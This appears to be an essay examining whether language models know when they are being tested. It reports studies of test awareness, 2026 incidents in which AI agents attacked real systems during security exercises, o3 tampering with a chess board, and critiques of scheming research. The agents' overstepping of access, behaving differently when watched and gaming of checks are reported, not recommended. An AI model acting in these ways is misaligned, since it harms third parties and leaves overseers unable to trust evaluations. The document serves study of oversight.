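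### Saying that it is a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to see whether the models raise the question themselves. Li and colleagues trace the first report to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place sentence in a retrieval task and suggested that someone had put it there as a joke or a test. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

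OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past sessions and removed the final turn from each. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn while another model imitated the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which were real work. This suggests that Astra can sometimes tell the simulation from real work, but it is not strong evidence, because several models produced the original sessions and 0.76% is therefore not Astra's own rate of false alarms.

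The rates are much higher in more artificial settings. Apollo Research ran Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Partly because of these rates, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in the environments was not substantial evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 also mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

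Recognising a test is also different from knowing what it is for. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model faces a very hard security exercise, and the researchers watch whether it attacks a neighbouring system that isn't part of the task. OpenAI doesn't count general awareness of being tested as awareness of this trap. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol's also touched on the trap.

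### Representing it without saying so

A model can also register a test internally without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair they subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, then averaged the 16 differences to get a direction v, which they scaled to length 1. The score of any new prompt is

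s = a · v

where a is the list of activations at the end of the prompt. A low score means that the network's state resembles the one produced by the evaluator prompts.

At the best layer of each model, this score separated real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. The two sets differ in style as well as purpose, so the direction may partly reflect the style of test questions. But the direction came from prompts about who was listening, which suggests that it also relates to evaluation.

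The models rarely said anything about a test. Another model graded their answers to the honesty questions for signs that they were aware of being tested, from 0 for no signs to 3 for changing strategy because of it, and gave 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score correlated only weakly with these grades, below 0.19 in every model, about the same as a random direction.

Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations of four models towards the evaluator side as the models wrote. This raised the average grade for signs of awareness by about 0.2 points in one model and by up to 1.5 in another. So the direction can make a model talk about tests, though it doesn't reliably do so in ordinary runs. In the two models whose training the researchers could follow, the distinction was present after the first stage, when the models had learned only to predict text. It became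 clearer once the developers trained them to follow instructions.

Larger commercial models show a similar mismatch. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of being tested without any mention of it in 6.5% of conversation turns, a mention without internal signs in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. If the method is reliable, the model mentioned its awareness in fewer than one in twenty of the turns where it was aware. The turns with a mention but no internal signs suggest that the method misses some cases, or that a model can write "this may be a test" without being in the internal state that usually goes with a test. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests and does not always put it into words.

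### Acting on it

If a model has an internal state that represents being tested, and uses it, changing that state should change the model's behavior. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations connected with awareness of tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while other measures changed little, according to the result quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. One interpretation is that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it represents its situation as a possible test. Anthropic also suggested that checking for a test is part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same in real use.

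*Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's written reasoning during tests for covert misbehaviour. Reasoning about being in a test could make covert actions less common, and removing that reasoning could make them more common. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. Anthropic thought that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. So test awareness stated in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain its better record, though unstated awareness might.

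OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor a model, and *oversight gaming* for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test is supposed to show. It uses another model to read the reasoning and judge which of these has occurred, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

*Xeno-Interpretability* suggests treating test awareness as a collection of partly related phenomena rather than as one property that a model has or lacks. The experiments fit this suggestion well, since a model's saying that it is being tested, representing that it is and acting on it can each occur without at least one of the others, and intervening on one sometimes affects another.

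### When the exercise was real

In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software) acted on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest account of what the models took their situation to be. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave them access, and in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic bases its statements about what the models "believed" or "recognised" largely on their written reasoning.

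Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it didn't stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this was the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never returned to the question, and even took other people's automated systems for scripted actors.
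- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. When it found evidence that one had no connection with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The date was correct, so Mythos 5 was wrong about the time as well as the place. A model learns from text that ends before its release, so without other information it may assume the present is earlier than it is. A person who woke from a long sleep might also doubt a newspaper's date, but she could check it by asking other people.

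Opus 4.7's runs show that whether a system is real and whether it is part of the exercise are separate questions. Security firms sometimes test real systems with their owners' permission, and a Go match is a game even when the prize money is real. So Opus 4.7 could have correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as a permitted target. Anthropic's account is not quite consistent. It attributes that reasoning to two of the four runs, but later says that whenever a model recognised a system as real and carried on, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few runs, which were not designed as a comparison.

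The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is less certain about a separate incident in late July. The agents had deliberately been given internet access, but in 10 of AISI's 122 runs they took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its analysis so far is mixed, and that it can't yet be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It finds that they knew a program would score them, wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers, and recognised that the attack was outside their task.

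AISI later studied the problem in a safer setting by putting Astra into simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI published the results in September. Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. It also attacked some simulated targets that were outside the exercise. If it did so only when it had correctly recognized them as fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI points out that models in earlier incidents had called real surroundings simulated before acting, so Astra might make the same mistake. AISI is still investigating whether Astra's suspicions affect its behavior.

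### Whether any of this is knowledge

On most accounts, knowing something requires being right, and not merely by luck. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it. Similarly, a model that suspected every conversation was a test would be right in every test without knowing anything about its situation. This worry is realistic. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, six models answered two questions about real coding sessions, and about half the time they answered that the session was a test.

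By this standard, Mythos 5 didn't know it was in a simulation, because it wasn't in one. There is a stronger case that the research model knew its target was real, because its conclusion was true, rested on relevant evidence, and changed what the model did next.

A functionalist has reason to take that case seriously. She holds that a belief that something is real is a state that evidence produces and that affects action together with the system's other states. She can allow that Opus 4.7 had the same belief even though it carried on. Two people may both see that a door is locked, and only one may try to force it. What a system does also depends on its other beliefs and on its goals, if it has any.

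This is difficult for a functionalist because no single state seems to play the whole role of a belief. A model's internal state may indicate that it is in a test while its words don't, and GPT-5.4's answers varied with the question. People can be divided like this too. Someone standing on the glass floor of a tower may sincerely say that it is safe while her legs shake. We usually say that she knows it is safe, because her fear doesn't change what she says, plans or advises others to do. With a language model, it is less clear which part should determine what we say it believes. A functionalist could say that it partly believes it is in a test, or that "believes" is too coarse a word for what researchers have found.

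Searle would not count any of these states as knowledge. Like the person in the Chinese room, someone who carried out Mythos 5's calculations by hand could produce the sentence "this is only a simulation" without having any opinion about whether the target was real. Defenders of the systems reply would again say that this person is only part of the system, so the person's lack of an opinion doesn't show that the system lacks one.

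Searle's view makes it harder to say what went wrong in the Anthropic incident. Anthropic says the models had a false belief, and suggests that they might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. Anyone could test this by changing the prompt. Biologists give a similar explanation of why a displaced desert ant looks for its nest in the wrong place. Searle can accept the prediction and call the belief "as-if", as he did with the thirsty lawn. But then he needs another explanation of why correcting the "as-if" belief should change the behaviour, and the obvious one describes the same causal role without the word "belief".

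Even people who agree that models have such beliefs can disagree about their content. The toad's state might indicate flies or just small dark moving things, and a model's state might indicate tests or just text that looks like a test. The difference matters when a simulation is realistic or a real situation looks staged. In the second case, a model that concludes "test" is mistaken if its state indicates tests, which is how we would naturally describe it. If the state indicates only that the text looks staged, the state is correct and the model's mistake was to rely on it. Mythos 5's written reasoning is some evidence for the first description, since the model considered what would follow if the internet was real and then argued that it wasn't. Searle would reply that the model only produced the words a person would use to make that argument.

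## Agency and trust: does understanding matter for safety?

In October 2014 John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books, in an essay called "What Your Computer Can't Know". Bostrom, a philosopher, argues in the book that a machine far more capable than people could destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal. Searle thought there was no such danger, because a computer has no goals.

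MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The reply quotes a passage in which he repeats his claim that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of anything. If he is right, a computer that doesn't know it is playing a game presumably can't know that it is attacking anyone either, but it is less clear why that should reassure us.

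### Searle's argument against Bostrom

Searle didn't set out his argument in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. Apart from how people interpret them, computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".
2. Only something that has these could set out, of its own accord, to destroy us.
3. Therefore no computer could set out, of its own accord, to destroy us.
4. If no computer could do that, there is no real danger of superintelligent computers killing us by themselves.
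5. Therefore there is no real danger of this.

The first premise depends on Searle's claim that computation is observer-relative. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes an example in which a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that people interpret as addition. Searle defends the second premise by saying that a malicious motive has to be real, and that a motive can't be real without consciousness.

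He conceded that computers can be dangerous, since a conscious person could easily program robots to kill every human they recognised. He also allowed that people might build a conscious brain from other materials, as they have built artificial hearts without muscle. His reassurance therefore covers only machines that do nothing more than compute.

### Winning without wanting to

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had used game-playing machines as evidence against a similar reassurance more than fifty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always control it.

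Wiener explained that the simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, a checkers program of this kind could clearly outplay its programmer, who had chosen the features but not the strategy that beat him.

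Wiener drew two warnings from this. The first was that machines may act too fast for people to intervene. People may be able to understand in principle everything a machine does, but only after it has done it, like a driver who sees the wall too late to stop. The second was that a machine may be given the wrong objective. He expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because humanity wouldn't survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country.

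The general who uses a copy of AlphaGo Zero to model encirclements would be in this position if he let it command his troops. The program would choose moves by their chance of winning under the rules of Go, which let a player sacrifice any number of stones to win by half a point. The effect on the soldiers would be the same whether the program's states were about soldiers, stones or nothing.

Bostrom's argument is a more general version of Wiener's. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off, even if it hated nobody. MIRI points out that *Superintelligence* takes no position on consciousness and, in a footnote, calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to its concerns. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

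The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that a badly chosen objective can do so much damage because a system that optimises some variables will often push others to extremes, including ones that people care about. AlphaGo, for example, sacrificed its winning margin, giving away points whenever that made a win slightly safer. This is harmless in Go, but a program that ran a factory might sacrifice a town's water supply to meet its objective.

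Russell also says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The Go programs don't support this part of the argument. Switching AlphaGo off would cause it to lose the game, but it never tries to prevent this, because it can only choose moves on a board and has no state that represents being switched off. The danger Bostrom describes requires a system with a wider range of actions and a model of the world that includes itself. These conditions are demanding, but they concern how a system works and what people connect it to, and they don't include consciousness.

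### The step that fails

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, says that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars are already dangerous enough for their makers to work hard on safety. Hibbard adds that a machine could go wrong without malice, by deluding itself about what it observes or by changing the people whose approval it is supposed to earn.

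Searle considered the suggestion that only behaviour matters. He agreed that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious, but thought a threat from a malicious superintelligence was different. A commenter in Forumite's discussion thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) objects that Searle supports this by comparing human thought with a laptop's spell-checker, and that this comparison can't rule out a computer ever having the kind of motives Bostrom's argument requires.

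In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion, which makes his reply especially hard for Searle to resist. He uses the prefix "z-", for "zombie", for anything that functions as a mental state in a machine without consciousness. A chess program has a z-desire to win. As it plays against itself and adjusts its evaluations, it may come to rate positions with both rooks on a certain file more highly, and it then has a z-desire to put them there, though no programmer told it to. It beats its opponents just as thoroughly as if the desire were real. A more powerful machine could similarly form a z-desire to get rid of people who were in its way, and they would be in danger even if Searle were right that the desire wasn't real.

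This shows that the argument fails at step 4. If "of its own accord" means "from real, conscious motives", the second premise is true almost by definition. But then the conclusion that no computer could attack us of its own accord doesn't rule out a computer killing us without such motives and without anyone having told it to. If the phrase means only "without anyone having told it to", step 4 is more plausible, but the second premise is false, because the rooks end up on their file without instructions.

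Searle's comparisons with simulations don't help his case on safety. Although a simulated fire burns nothing, a computer that opens a real gas valve can start a real one. Ned O'Gorman points out in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that an artificial heart duplicates a real heart's pumping but doesn't skip a beat in terror. Similarly, a dangerous machine would need to duplicate only the human power to bring about one outcome rather than another in changing circumstances. A Go program already has a little of that power within its game.

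The objection to step 4 doesn't show that computers have agency, so the first premise may still be true. The objection also doesn't show that the danger is large. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. This is a good example of harm without motives, but the software wasn't pursuing anything very effectively, and it didn't resist being stopped. Whether a future system might do these things is an engineering question that Searle's philosophy of mind can't answer.

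### Floridi's objection to both sides

The other book in Searle's review was *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, who thinks Searle and Bostrom's supporters are both wasting their time. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), Floridi described two "churches". Singularitarians believe superintelligent machines are coming and may dominate us. AItheists, among whom he counts Searle, believe machines can't think and conclude there is nothing to discuss.

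Floridi agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing. He thinks computers succeed because people have filled the world with devices and data that suit these machines, which can therefore take over tasks without understanding, much as a dishwasher washes dishes. True artificial intelligence is logically possible, he says, but so implausible that fear of it is laughable. In his view the serious risk is that people will misuse ordinary digital technology, and the letters H.A.L. in his title stand for "Humanity At Large".

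His emphasis on misuse doesn't depend on any theory of mind, and people can do great harm with machines that understand nothing. But his dismissal of the other risk doesn't fit well with his explanation of why machines succeed. If a system can outperform people at more and more tasks without understanding them, it is hard to see why it would need understanding to do one of them in a harmful way that nobody intended. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents attacked real companies that nobody had meant them to attack, aren't clear cases of misuse, although human mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to some of them.

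His confidence about what machines would be able to do now also looks misplaced. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program passed the Turing test at the annual Loebner Prize contest by July 2018. None did, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, judges in five-minute conversations took it for the human 73% of the time.

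Floridi makes a more useful point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where he objects to Searle's division of everything into the observer-independent and the observer-relative. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but not on anyone's opinion, so sand isn't food for us even if someone thinks it is. Searle's published reply defends his view of information and doesn't discuss the example. A program's danger to people likewise depends on what it does and how they are exposed to it, whether or not anyone interprets its states as computations.

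### What a system has grasped

Understanding matters for safety even though Searle's argument fails. Suppose two Go programs have each won every game so far. One has a general way of judging whether a group can escape capture, and the other has thousands of local shortcuts that happen to give the same answers in every position tested. We can't predict from their identical records which program will fail when an opponent builds something odd. For that, we have to know what each program understands. KataGo's record misled people in this way, as its defeats by rings of stones showed.

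A program can also learn the wrong target. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so more tests on levels like these would not have shown whether the program was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had apparently learned to head for the end of the level.

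A good grasp of a situation doesn't make a system safe. A con artist may understand his victim better than the victim's friends do. Wiener compared the problem to slavery, in which the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also completely obedient, and can't fully have both. A machine with bad aims would be harder to stop if it understood people better, just as KataGo would be harder to beat if it understood capture better.

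The same is true of understanding instructions. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A current language model would probably not misinterpret the wish in that way, because it has learned a great deal from text about what people mean. So one kind of literal-mindedness that worried Wiener may be less dangerous than he expected. But Bostrom anticipated this in *Superintelligence*, where he argues that an AI might realise its makers meant something else and carry on anyway, because its goal is what they specified.

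"Grasp" in this sense depends only on functional organisation. Searle can agree that KataGo will mishandle rings and that the other program ran past the coin, since he thinks that a program fully determines what a computer does. He would not call any of it understanding. Predicting how a system will behave in a new situation therefore does not require settling whether it is conscious or whether its states have original intentionality.

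### "Deceives" and "schemes"

Researchers who test language models for dangerous behaviour often describe it in words normally used for people. They ask whether models deceive, pretend or scheme, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want them to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise much of this research. They say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

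"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and people were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and repeatedly asked for an orange. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and hadn't ruled out more ordinary explanations.

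Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In another, models played chess against a strong engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because they might be meant to confuse the engine, even though they may just be bad moves.

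In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting aims, such as completing a set of tasks and allowing itself to be shut down, and report that it sometimes follows the more alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver in the same way, although neither choice would threaten anyone.

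Summerfield and colleagues also object to mental terms such as "deceive" and "pretend". To deceive someone, an agent must mislead them with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. To pretend, it must have an identity of its own, separate from the part it is playing. Language models can take on many roles, so the researchers compare them to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt anyone, or that he will do so after the performance.

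The adversary that beat KataGo set a trap, but it didn't deceive KataGo in the sense used here, since every stone was in plain view. The Go-trained language model LoGos often called a move "atari" when it wasn't. We can't tell from its words alone whether this was only a mistake. It was if the model's internal states were also wrong about the group's liberties. If they correctly registered the liberties at the time, the false label would meet one condition for deception.

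### Replies to the criticism

One reply that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is that a single case is enough to show what a model *can* do, which is what matters if the worst case is a catastrophe. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and we can tell which only from a pattern of calls. This is a good answer if we are asking about a model's tendencies but not its abilities, because a model that has once broken into a computer was able to do so, whatever led it to.

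Another reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They respond that this is a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They underestimate the problem that Wiener described. The fact that a model was only following instructions is reassuring only if the instructions cover everything that matters. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom follows its instructions completely and almost drowns the boy.

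Researchers also point to models' written reasoning, which sometimes spells out a plan to mislead. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive, but note that written reasoning may reflect only part of the process that produces an answer. They fully accept the objection that models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so there may sometimes be good reasons to publish early.

The comparison with an actor has limits. Summerfield and colleagues cite *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, for the idea that models play roles. The paper also warns that a model playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really does. An actor playing a gangster carries an unloaded gun, but a model with software tools can send real messages and delete real files. The comparison does show that we shouldn't assume a model will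 behave the same way in another role. Researchers can test whether it does by varying the role and the instructions, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

Their criticisms apply to studies published by mid-2025. The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as stories that researchers wrote to get a dramatic result. But it is still hard to say whether "scheming" is the right word, since some of the agents apparently mistook real targets for part of an exercise, and someone who makes that mistake isn't scheming.

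### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

If "schemes" implies beliefs and aims, we need a way to decide whether a model has them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide this question into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them.

They answer yes to the first part. They argue that language models meet the key conditions of each of the main theories of what makes a state represent something, including those based on information, causes, structure and history. They rely partly on experiments such as those with Othello-GPT. They consider the evidence on the second part inconclusive. Some of it comes from economic games, in which models make choices that seem to reflect preferences.

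Dispositions are harder to establish because we recognise a desire by seeing an agent pursue the same outcome by different means. A Go player who wants to save a group will extend it, connect it or capture the stones around it, depending on what her opponent does. If a model makes a generous offer in one version of a game and a selfish one when someone rewords the instructions, it isn't clear that it wanted either result. People are inconsistent too, but usually less so. Controlled experiments are the natural way to look for stable aims, so Summerfield and colleagues' call for them is helpful even to those who disagree with their conclusions.

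David Chalmers wants researchers to look for these states directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that finding the concepts active inside a system isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

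He proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system records the first one's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log could help settle the dispute about deception. If it recorded the correct number of liberties when the output misstated it, that would be much better evidence of deception than the output alone.

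Nobody can yet produce such a log. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered a language model's activity so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change affected something like a belief. But when researchers asked the model which tower Rome has, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The method also works for only one proposition at a time, which researchers must choose in advance, and it doesn't currently apply to goals, which matter most for safety.

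Chalmers mentions a common principle for identifying a system's goals. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. This describes KataGo's losses well. KataGo estimated that its ring was safe, and its moves would have won if that had been so. Even when it lost, then, it acted as if it wanted to win but was wrong about the board.

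Chalmers avoids claiming that such systems have minds. He allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat may have, since it represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims at 70. These serve much the same purpose as Häggström's z-beliefs and z-desires. To predict and prevent harm, we need words such as "deceives" to imply only these attitudes, so here too only functional organisation matters. Blaming a model for deceiving us is different, because blame seems to presuppose an agent that could have cared about the truth. Those who think caring requires consciousness will say there is nobody to blame. O'Gorman worried that people already treat computers as agents with beliefs and desires. The worry is reasonable if such language leads people to shift responsibility from a company to its product, but less so if it only helps them predict what the product will do.

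### Trusting and relying

Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, since they had only relied on his habits. Baier held that when we trust people, we depend on their goodwill towards us, and they can betray us.

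In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Mark Ryan uses this distinction to criticise the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for "trustworthy AI". His argument is roughly this:

1. To trust something, and not merely rely on it, is to depend on its goodwill or to hold it responsible for what it does.
2. An AI system has no feelings towards anyone, and nobody can hold it responsible.
3. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them.

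A Go student who studies with KataGo relies on it as Kant's neighbours relied on him. If the program rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, it misleads her but does not wrong her, whereas a teacher who carelessly gave her the same advice would have let her down.

C. Thi Nguyen disputes the premise about trust in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), arguing that we also trust things. A climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold. In this sense people can trust machines, and the danger is that they will do so too readily. Much of the disagreement comes from using "trust" in two senses, both of which matter. Nguyen describes an attitude people do take toward machines, while Baier and Ryan describe a kind of trust that machines may not be able to deserve.

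If goodwill is a feeling, an AI system without consciousness has none. A functionalist could instead describe goodwill as a lasting tendency to look after someone's interests because that person needs help, and a machine might have that tendency. Searle would call this "as-if" goodwill, and Baier's neighbours would presumably want to know whether anyone was really concerned for them.

For safety, though, much of the value of trust is functional. We can check a tool only in situations where we have tried it, but we expect a trusted adviser to notice when she is out of her depth and say so, even in a situation neither of us foresaw. KataGo usually gave no such warning until it was about to lose a ring of stones. We would have more reason to rely on a program that recognised its own uncertainty, and it could do this without any feelings about its users. But whether we should feel betrayed when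 it fails seems to depend on whether it had any attitude towards us.

### Assertions, promises and testimony

People rely on language models mostly by believing what they write. Whether a model can assert anything depends on what an assertion is. If asserting something means expressing a belief, a model can do it only if it has beliefs, which depends on how much a belief requires beyond its functional role. If asserting something means committing oneself to defend a claim and answer for it, a model can defend the claim but bears no consequences if the claim is wrong. And if a model's words mean nothing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, it can't assert anything on either account.

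Promising is more demanding. According to Searle's analysis in *Speech Acts* (1969), someone who promises undertakes an obligation and intends her words to place her under it, even if she secretly plans to break the promise. A chatbot that writes "I'll check your game again tomorrow" may have no memory of the conversation the next day and no way to start a new one. Engineers could correct this functional failing, but it would still be unclear whether the chatbot was obliged to check the game, as a person would be, because memory alone doesn't seem enough for an obligation.

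A company can be bound by what its chatbot writes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate him, without needing to decide whether the chatbot understood what it had told him.

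Testimony raises a similar problem. When a thermometer shows 20 degrees, we treat the reading as evidence, but we don't take the thermometer's word for it. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells us something offers more than evidence, because she takes responsibility for its truth. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose a middle category. They argue that a machine's output can be "quasi-testimony", which works like testimony in some respects even though no person with moral standing gives it. One difference they list, that machines follow scripts in restricted contexts, no longer holds for language models. Another, that machines and people make different kinds of errors, still seems important.

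LoGos plays Go well but misuses the term "atari", so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model describes the task correctly. This affects how much weight to give a model's statements. Even someone who thinks a model can testify needs a record of how often it is right about the kind of claim it is making.

The record matters most when a model reports on its own conduct. When a developer asks an agent whether it stayed within its task, she mainly needs to know whether its reports vary with what it did, including when the truth would lose it a reward. An honest employee's answer carries weight partly because she would be ashamed to lie. A system without consciousness presumably feels no shame, but the developer can still test its reports by comparing them with the software's logs of its actions, preferably in cases where the agent has no sign that anyone is checking.
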